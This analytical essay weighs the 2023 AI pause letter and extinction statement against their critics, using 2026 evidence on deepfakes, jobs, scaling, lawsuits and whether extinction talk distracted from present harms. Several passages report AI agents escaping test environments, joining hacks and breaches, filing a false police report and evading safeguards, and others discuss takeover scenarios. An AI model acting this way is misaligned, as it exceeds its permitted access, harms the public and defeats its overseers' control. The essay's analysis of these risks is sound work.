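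The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 American midterm elections, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). It valued them at over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign, and thought the 2026 figure was almost certainly too low. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11".

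These figures support FLI's point about quantity, but they also fit Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The money spent on an advertisement goes mainly on distribution, which AI doesn't supply, so the campaigns still had to pay for it.

An Iranian operation is harder to reconcile with their view. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. AI helped with distribution as well as writing, because the text was good enough for editors to accept. OpenAI detected the operation and stopped it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who exposed the company's practices, told Xinhua that propagandists can also vary each post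 slightly until some get past a platform's filters.

Much less is known about whether any of this changes votes. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* cites a 2025 study which found that people struggle to recognise deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. But EDMO, a European disinformation research network, reported that Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, lost the 2026 election after using AI-generated material on an unprecedented scale. This defeat doesn't show that the material had no effect, since Fidesz might have done worse without it.

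There is newer evidence on careless reliance too. In an American survey reported by Xinhua, only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information. Yet one in five voters planned to use it to research a race on their ballot, and two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that they consistently challenged election conspiracies. But Ahmed reported that most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is real may therefore be relying on AI carelessly and falling for deliberate disinformation at once, which makes the two risks harder to separate than they were in 2023.

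### Jobs

Spinellis was annoyed that FLI asked about automating all jobs only after robots had displaced factory workers and online shops had ruined booksellers and travel agents. He thought it insulting to suggest that the office jobs now under threat were more meaningful.

AI has not ended work so far. In their essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about employment but not about safety. He found that American economic growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this is because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation before a new AI ability affects the economy.

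Low unemployment counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment within three years, but FLI had not given a date. It had asked whether people should automate all jobs, and nobody can answer that from the unemployment rate. The national figures can also hide a fall in hiring in particular occupations, so they don't show that workers are safe from AI.

They also do not test the alternative that Kapoor and Narayanan proposed, that power would move from workers to a few companies. People can keep their jobs and still lose bargaining power. Xinhua reported that the large AI companies were spending millions of dollars before the midterms to lobby against laws they opposed. This spending shows the companies' political ambitions more than their power over workers, though it fits the general worry about companies gaining power.

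### Did larger models stop mattering?

Kapoor and Narayanan claimed in 2023 that larger models were "no longer the primary driver" of progress. They expected new abilities and risks to come mainly from the thousands of applications developers were building around existing models. They also noted that a compressed model in the same class as GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, could already run on a 2020 laptop, so containment could not work.

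In late 2024 the claim looked prescient. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, described news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next generation of models. A year later Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had proved unreliable.

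Progress continued, however. Developers found that models do better when they spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. In a mid-2026 review of its own predictions, UX Tigers credits this method with changing the field in 2024 and 2025. It lists the method beside two older sources of progress, pretraining on huge amounts of data and reinforcement learning, both of which improve the model itself rather than the applications around it. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that size alone would not drive progress, but they underestimated how much companies would still gain by training better models.

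A model cannot always be separated from the software around it. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues complained that nobody outside Google could tell whether the result came from a better model or from the effort put into the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines. They accepted that evidence was mounting of agents working on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

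The change also weakens FLI's reply about the threshold. A limit on training computation does not cover the computation a model uses later, when it reasons about a problem. Under such a rule, a company could have kept improving its products throughout the pause.

The critics' division between real and speculative risks has held up least well on security. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that existing chatbots had dangerous flaws and that these required no leap in ability. But stronger models brought a different kind of security problem. In summer 2026, swarms of AI agents escaped from their test environments and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). The attacks were both security failures, which Kapoor and Narayanan had called a real risk, and a limited loss of control, which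 they had dismissed as science fiction.

Kapoor has since agreed on some policies with forecasters who take superintelligence seriously and expect much more dramatic changes than he does. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), they support independent audits, transparency from developers and government capacity to track AI. FLI had asked for audits and tracking in its March 2023 letter, but that part of the letter attracted the least attention.

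## What was the extinction statement criticised for?

Arvind Narayanan, who had accused the Future of Life Institute (FLI) of ignoring real harms in its pause letter, also objected to the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). He wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. The statement did not propose a pause or list dangers, so they questioned its wording, its priorities and the people who had signed it. Other critics suspected the company leaders who signed of advertising their products or seeking rules that suited them, or pointed out that signing had required no sacrifice from them.

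### Rogue machines and rogue humans

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan objected first to the statement's phrase "from AI". They admitted that it was ambiguous, but thought it suggested a machine acting on its own and left out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier.

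Supporters of the extinction statement replied that the signatories did worry about malicious use, as CAIS's press release and its later list of catastrophic risks confirm. The statement leaves the cause of extinction open, but someone who read only its 22 words could not know that CAIS was worried about people misusing AI as well as about AI systems themselves.

The possibility of a rogue human also weakens the critics' own argument. Later in the article, they treat extinction as remote because a runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody can predict. If a person with AI could do the same damage much sooner, the danger is less remote than they suggest, which is a reason to give it more priority.

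Their point about power is harder to answer. They thought the greatest risks had usually come from people who control a technology and use it to accumulate wealth and power. Somebody could do that with AI without killing anyone, so a statement about extinction doesn't cover it. FLI's letter had at least objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders".

### Does a priority have to be urgent?

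The three critics wrote that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems. They considered the COVID-19 pandemic still under way when CAIS published its statement, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Climate change, which CAIS did not mention, had very likely begun. They doubted that extinction from AI was equally pressing.

CAIS asked only for "a" global priority, which is less than the critics' definition requires. But it listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so it was fair to ask whether AI belonged there.

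One reply was that extinction is final, while a society can recover from inequality or biased decisions. This shows that extinction would be worse, but how much effort should go into preventing it also depends on how likely it is and whether the effort would help.

A better reply is that if it takes twenty years to learn how to control very capable AI, and such AI is twenty years away, the work has to start now. Several signatories expected such AI sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, was predicting human-level AI within a decade.

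In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because hell is infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning even a minuscule chance of extinction would outrank every other problem. The four researchers, one of them a Google vice president, noted that societies don't behave this way. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on deflecting one because a strike is so unlikely.

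The critics are right about infinities, but the case for the extinction statement doesn't depend on an infinite loss. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, slightly more than the official death toll of COVID-19. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. The disagreement is about the probability, for which CAIS gave no estimate, and about whether anybody knows how to reduce it.

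### Why didn't the signatories shut down their own systems?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan then argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything to national governments. The researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. If the signatories thought the danger was distant, as the critics suspected most did, they should put nearer harms first.

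The usual answer to the first half is that no company can solve the problem by stopping alone, because a less careful competitor would take the lead and leave the world in more danger. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason to go ahead whatever the others do.

The prisoner's dilemma explains why Sam Altman did not switch off ChatGPT, but not why he and the other chief executives did not ask for everyone to stop together. The dilemma is a good argument for the pause letter, in which FLI had proposed a joint pause for this reason two months earlier, and which the executives had not signed.

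By 2026 some of them had moved in that direction. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that heads of major AI companies had voiced support for slowing development so that safety measures could catch up. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September 2026 and said it would not resume without additional safeguards. OpenAI later said the pause had ended on 1 October. A company can evidently stop alone for a week or two, but this pause was too short to test whether it could keep a longer one going.

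The choice is also less stark than the critics suggested. A signatory might think there was a 5% chance of extinction over the next thirty years, a risk neither imminent nor remote enough to ignore. That person could sensibly work on making current systems safe and still want governments to prepare for more dangerous ones.

The three critics drew two conclusions for signatories who did think the danger was distant. First, governments should give more weight to the harm that AI was already doing, because they could reduce it without waiting for a scientific advance. The critics added that a society that neglected present risks gave little reason to trust it with future ones. Second, experts should talk less about what to fear and more about what to do, including asking whether a democratic majority supported building "god-like AI" at all.

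These critics still wanted extreme risks to be discussed, and favoured institutions that would reduce existing harms and prepare for new ones. CAIS endorsed similar policies a week after its statement, so the two sides disagreed more about which danger to emphasise than about remedies.

The assumption that the danger was far off has become a poor description of what experts in the industry believe. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, supported him. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. His figure is a personal judgement and other experts would put it far lower, but it covers the next ten years, so critics cannot dismiss his worry as one about the distant future.

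### Doubts about the danger itself

Some critics did not think AI could cause extinction, or thought it very unlikely. One was Andrew Ng, who had also opposed the pause. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) accepted that AI could produce bias and wrong answers, displace workers and concentrate power, but struggled to see how it could wipe out humanity. The fears reminded him of earlier panics, such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever. He admitted that the fear of AI was more intense and had the support of scientists he respected. He therefore promised to speak to people who believed in the danger and report back.

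Explaining their doubts, Richards and his co-authors wrote that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. Superior intelligence does not decide the outcome. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction of species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

These critics argued that AI could not do any of these things by itself. People supply its electricity and chips, build its data centres and decide whether to connect it to weapons. A superintelligent system would know that it needed humans, much as humans need plants for oxygen. It could do without people only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation. Each step would be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger growing and intervene.

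This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a machine with no human help. It applies less well to a person who uses AI to design a pathogen, because a pathogen doesn't need an automated economy. Richards and colleagues acknowledged that AI might be involved in the deaths of millions, but thought flawed systems were more likely to cause this than superintelligent ones.

Checkpoints also help only if people notice them in time. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against AI developers, OpenAI took days to discover that hundreds of its AI agents were involved in the July 2026 breach. A fully automated mining industry would be harder to overlook than a hack, though.

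### Was the statement an advertisement?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in Undark why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He argued that people who believe AI could end humanity will also believe that it is enormously powerful and that its developers are doing important work. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote. He said businesses would buy AI for fear of falling behind, and American politicians would avoid regulating it for fear of China.

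Calo claimed that the warning suited the industry, which could be true even if the warning was honest. He knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends, and thought that most were genuinely concerned.

The cruder version of the charge, that the executives invented the danger to sell software, has a lot of evidence against it. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who signed the statement, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters* asked why Altman held no equity in OpenAI if he only wanted to get rich, and why academics had signed if the motive was purely commercial.

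That article's author was unsympathetic to the signatories. He thought the most extreme of them believed in the danger with almost religious conviction and wanted the world to treat its other problems as less important. He considered this worse than ordinary greed, because sincere and influential people are harder to resist. He added that most signatories held milder views.

The industry was also divided over the extinction statement. Meta's leaders did not sign it, and a Google vice president helped write the article comparing fears of extinction to Pascal's wager. If warning about extinction were an obvious way to sell AI, more companies would presumably have done it.

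More recent warnings from inside the companies look even less like advertising. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. But none of this evidence shows whether the May 2023 statement brought in customers or investors, so Calo's milder claim could still be true.

### Did the companies want to write their own rules?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan accused the industry leaders of proposing regulations that would "further cement their power". They compared these leaders to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

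They did not name the regulations, but Altman had suggested to the Senate two weeks earlier that the government should license the most capable models. A large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but a small competitor may not. Richards and his co-authors worried about limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Such limits might help keep a dangerous AI from spreading, but could also hinder efforts to prevent monopolies and make AI more transparent.

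Companies can benefit from the rules that governments don't write, too. Ng argued that regulators who spend their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing, are not passing laws on privacy, transparency or competition. Those laws would be less convenient for technology companies. Calo found it telling that Altman had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe if its regulations became too burdensome. (Altman said within days that he had no plans to leave.)

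A California bill, SB 1047, provided a better test in 2024. Co-sponsored by CAIS's lobbying arm, it would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic won amendments and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 California adopted a lighter law that Anthropic had endorsed, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

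SB 1047 would have burdened the largest developers and spared small ones, so it was poorly suited to keeping out competitors. OpenAI's opposition is therefore weak evidence about whether the company wanted rules that would keep them out. But OpenAI did oppose a bill that the statement's organisers had helped to write, even though its chief executive had signed the statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk to be a global priority. Anthropic's record is more consistent with its leader's signature, although it too preferred the weaker versions of the bill.

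The consumer group Public Citizen has made a similar complaint about a later letter. Its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft of issuing warnings while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. OpenAI says it wants rules for the entire industry, not for one company. A firm would take that position whether it feared losing ground to its rivals or wanted to delay regulation for as long as possible.

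### What did a signature cost?

Nobody who signed the extinction statement promised to do anything. Calo thought this was part of its appeal, since it takes far less sacrifice to point to a hypothetical threat than to deal with errors, bias, surveillance or lost jobs. Technology companies had recently laid off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff, and investors had rewarded the companies for it. Calo predicted that "mitigating" extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories.

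This criticism describes the text correctly. But Hendrycks wanted industry leaders to admit publicly what they had been saying privately, and for that purpose who signed mattered more than what they promised. Once the statement was published on 30 May 2023 with signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, politicians could no longer easily assume that only outsiders and eccentrics worried about extinction. CAIS would probably have lost some of those signatures if the statement had included a binding demand.

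Signing demanded little of the signatories, which makes some signatures more informative than others. Academics with no product to sell had little to gain by exaggerating, so their signatures are decent evidence of what they believed. A chief executive's signature is weaker evidence if Calo is right that the warning was good for business. When CAIS later sponsored SB 1047, it asked for much more than the workshops and white papers Calo had predicted.

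### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reported their allegation that the companies knowingly created dangerous technology. The companies' leaders' own warnings help prove this, because a company can hardly call a danger unforeseeable after its chief executive has described it.

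The nonprofits wrote about these warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." In the first eleven paragraphs of their complaint, they quote the companies individually and do not mention the CAIS statement. They cite Altman's 2015 blog post, Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

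Such quotations help the nonprofits more than the statement would. A person who signed CAIS's statement agreed that AI in general posed a risk, without conceding that their own company's products did. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta never signed it, but the complaint quotes them.

The complaint reports that Altman "announced" in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but a fuller version of the remark is less damning. A Hawaii resident quoted it in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* to explain his federal lawsuit. In that version Altman said "sort of lead to the end of the world", and the plaintiff conceded that he was probably joking. The lawsuit asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show that it had the safety measures it had itself called for.

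The nonprofits also point to harm that has already happened. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Public Citizen announced the lawsuit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), whose full title also names bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

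The demand made by four nonprofits suing AI companies resembles FLI's more than anything in the CAIS statement. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that they want the court to prohibit systems more capable than the companies' best models on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI from independently directing research into more capable AI. FLI similarly set its ceiling at GPT-4, but for six months and without court enforcement. Hetzscholdt, a technology commentator, found the evidence of AI systems evading their safeguards credible, but doubted that the law allows a court to suspend a whole category of technology.

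Even if the nonprofits lose, the case shows that a public warning can become expensive years later. Company lawyers may well advise executives to say less, and the worries Hendrycks wanted aired would become private again. But companies that sell shares must still tell investors about serious risks. Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

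## Did talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics accused the signatories of both documents of distracting people from the damage AI was already doing. Two weeks before the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". They gave Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as examples, and asked people to focus on today's problems.

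### What the distraction hypothesis claims

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms. Testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened if fewer people had talked about extinction. Growing interest in biased algorithms doesn't refute the hypothesis, because that interest might otherwise have grown faster. Money spent on extinction research might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI, so a large budget for that research doesn't prove the hypothesis either.

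Talk of extinction could also draw away some kinds of attention but not others. A reader might worry less about bias, an editor might drop a story about underpaid workers, a foundation might move its grants, or a legislature might spend its session on a bill about catastrophes. People could go on worrying about bias while foundations lose interest in funding research on it.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possible effects. If the total amount of attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, any attention gained by extinction risk is taken from present harms. But publicity about extinction might also increase the total, and some of the new attention might go to bias or privacy.

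A falling share of coverage isn't enough to show that present harms lost attention, because total coverage may have grown. Suppose journalists write 100 articles a month about AI's dangers, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms. Coverage of extinction then rises to 40 articles a month. If the total stays at 100, articles about present harms drop to 60. If the total rises to 150, they increase to 110, even though their share falls from 90% to 73%.

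Häggström, a mathematician whose own work leans towards AI safety, had expected the two camps to accuse each other equally, but found that calls for the other side to leave the limelight came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. That field's history may explain this. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), many people who studied the harms of algorithms had struggled to attract attention and funding. Some had lost their jobs for raising these harms, often at companies that later invested heavily in alignment.

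### The argument from limited attention

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main complaints in it. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both effects would do damage even if talk of extinction drew no attention away from present harms such as bias.

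In their reply to the CAIS statement, Richards and colleagues argued that a focus on extinction could draw attention away from present harms because time and attention are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from each other about what to notice, so public debate tends to settle on a few issues. They imagined a rule requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about how their work might add to existential risk. The researchers might then neglect to ask whether their results were reproducible or whether their models amplified social biases.

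Richards and his co-authors gave no measurements, and they conceded that talk of rogue superintelligence draws politicians' and the public's attention to AI safety, which is similar to the spillover Häggström describes. Their argument is more plausible for laws than for private worries, because legislatures have limited time.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that the idea is already shaping policy and creating "lock-in effects". As examples, they cite Ursula von der Leyen's use of the CAIS statement, the Californian bill SB 1047, and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

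These examples show clearly that people who worried about extinction gained influence, but they don't show that anyone dropped a measure on bias or privacy to make room for extinction risk. A further example is hard to accept, because Bareis and colleagues credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but also call him an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster.

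### Two replies

The philosopher Huw Price answered the Nature editorial with a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". Under this rule, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Price illustrated the rule with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about frozen seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price thought even this rate was only a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. He doubted that Nature's editors had the expertise to dismiss the danger so confidently.

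Price was not a neutral judge. He noted in a preprint of his reply that he had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (Price, 2023). His rule gives a reason to spend some attention on extinction even if this takes some away from present harms, but it does not show that talk of extinction takes none. Price thought people could care about both, though he accepted that time and money are finite.

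Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at FLI, broke the distraction hypothesis down into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who want to regulate themselves, corporate messages about the future, and laws aimed at future systems. For each, they asked whether the effect existed, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

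Investment in generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction. Executives have influence in most industries, and those in tobacco and energy used it to play down risks. AI companies still had to answer for present harms. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate output of its image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

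Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis was largely unsupported, but accepted that some trade-offs were possible. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Their conclusion fairly reflects the evidence critics had offered by then. However, the governor's veto of SB 1047 is a weak example, because California's legislators had already spent time debating and passing the bill.

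### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence on individual concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

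The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, on AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

Participants in the first experiment then rated how far AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

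The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
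| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

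The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance, whereas distraction should have lowered them. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

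A result close to zero doesn't rule out a small effect. Based on a rough estimate from the published figures, the headlines in the third experiment are unlikely to have lowered any rating of immediate harm by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, so they may not have been picturing human extinction.

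The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results support. In a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. Häggström describes an earlier experiment by Friedrich with a similar result, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling AI ethics problems.

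None of this settles how talk of extinction affected institutions. Participants could give every danger the highest rating, but editors have limited space and foundations have limited money. (Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but their published test of the hypothesis uses the ratings.) Participants read a few headlines and answered immediately, whereas politicians heard warnings for months, some of them in person from the heads of AI companies. By 2024, the control group had also had a year to hear about extinction.

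The experiments also can't show whether the letter distracted people less than the statement did, because no group read a warning that combined extinction with propaganda and job losses, as FLI's letter roughly did.

### Searches, followers and news coverage

Häggström draws on an analysis that Erich Grunewald published in late 2023, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people focused on existential risk than to those focused on present harms, but was giving only his personal views. He complained that people on both sides had asserted their answer without looking for evidence, and he looked for some himself in internet searches, Twitter followers, grants and policy.

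For the searches, he used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. His model controlled for general interest in AI, which can raise both. It also assumed that no hidden cause affected both, which he admitted was unrealistic. For example, a scandal at OpenAI might make people search for extinction and copyright in the same week, and the model would treat one as the cause of the other.

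The results were mixed. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Grunewald called these effects relatively weak, since a rise of 0.3 would move an average week only to about the 62nd percentile. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4, and most of the other estimates were too close to zero to mean much.

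Even copyright drew considerably more searches after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the letter. If the model is right, attention to existential risk may have slowed that growth.

Grunewald also found that prominent critics, including Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring. Some of the new followers probably came because of the critics' attacks on the letter and the statement, and may not have become more interested in bias.

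Existential risk made up a small share of news coverage of AI's negative effects, which limits how much attention it could have drawn away from present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 16,312 English-language articles on these effects, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appear in 7.24% of them, privacy in 13.6%, discrimination and bias in 13.0%, and economic risks in about 25.3%. Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, present harms would have lost only about 7% of this coverage on average. The loss could have been greater in the weeks after the statement, which the study does not report separately.

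Journalists also seem to care more about tangible harms than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation was more prominent in the news than in a large collection of academic papers on AI risk, where it ranked seventh.

Vague warnings may draw more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction does. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports that the language of warning became up to three times as common after ChatGPT's launch, and that more articles mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining them. Readers of such articles learn that AI is dangerous but not how it could harm them, for example by rejecting their job application.

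### Grants

Grunewald's figures show no sudden drop in funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though without a timetable.

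Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have planned its August grants before either document appeared. Grunewald acknowledged this delay and thought his figures ruled out only the worst and most immediate losses.

A more recent paper, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), observes that past grant programmes, including one from OpenAI and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, mainly supported technical safety research with a focus on alignment. It gives cost as one reason. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Funders who want many results for their money would therefore favour technical papers even without talk of extinction.

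It is also difficult to sort grants into those that address present harms and those that address extinction risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) repeats the charge that focusing on existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention, without judging whether it is true. It also points out that both the safety and ethics communities want to understand what happens inside opaque models. A grant for that work might help a researcher looking for hidden goals as well as one looking for racial bias.

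### Laws and summits

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the CAIS statement. Its content suggests that talk of extinction had not crowded out other concerns in Washington. Grunewald noted that it dealt with bias, fraud, deception, privacy and the displacement of workers. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", though she had warned that month that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones shifts resources and "legislative attention".

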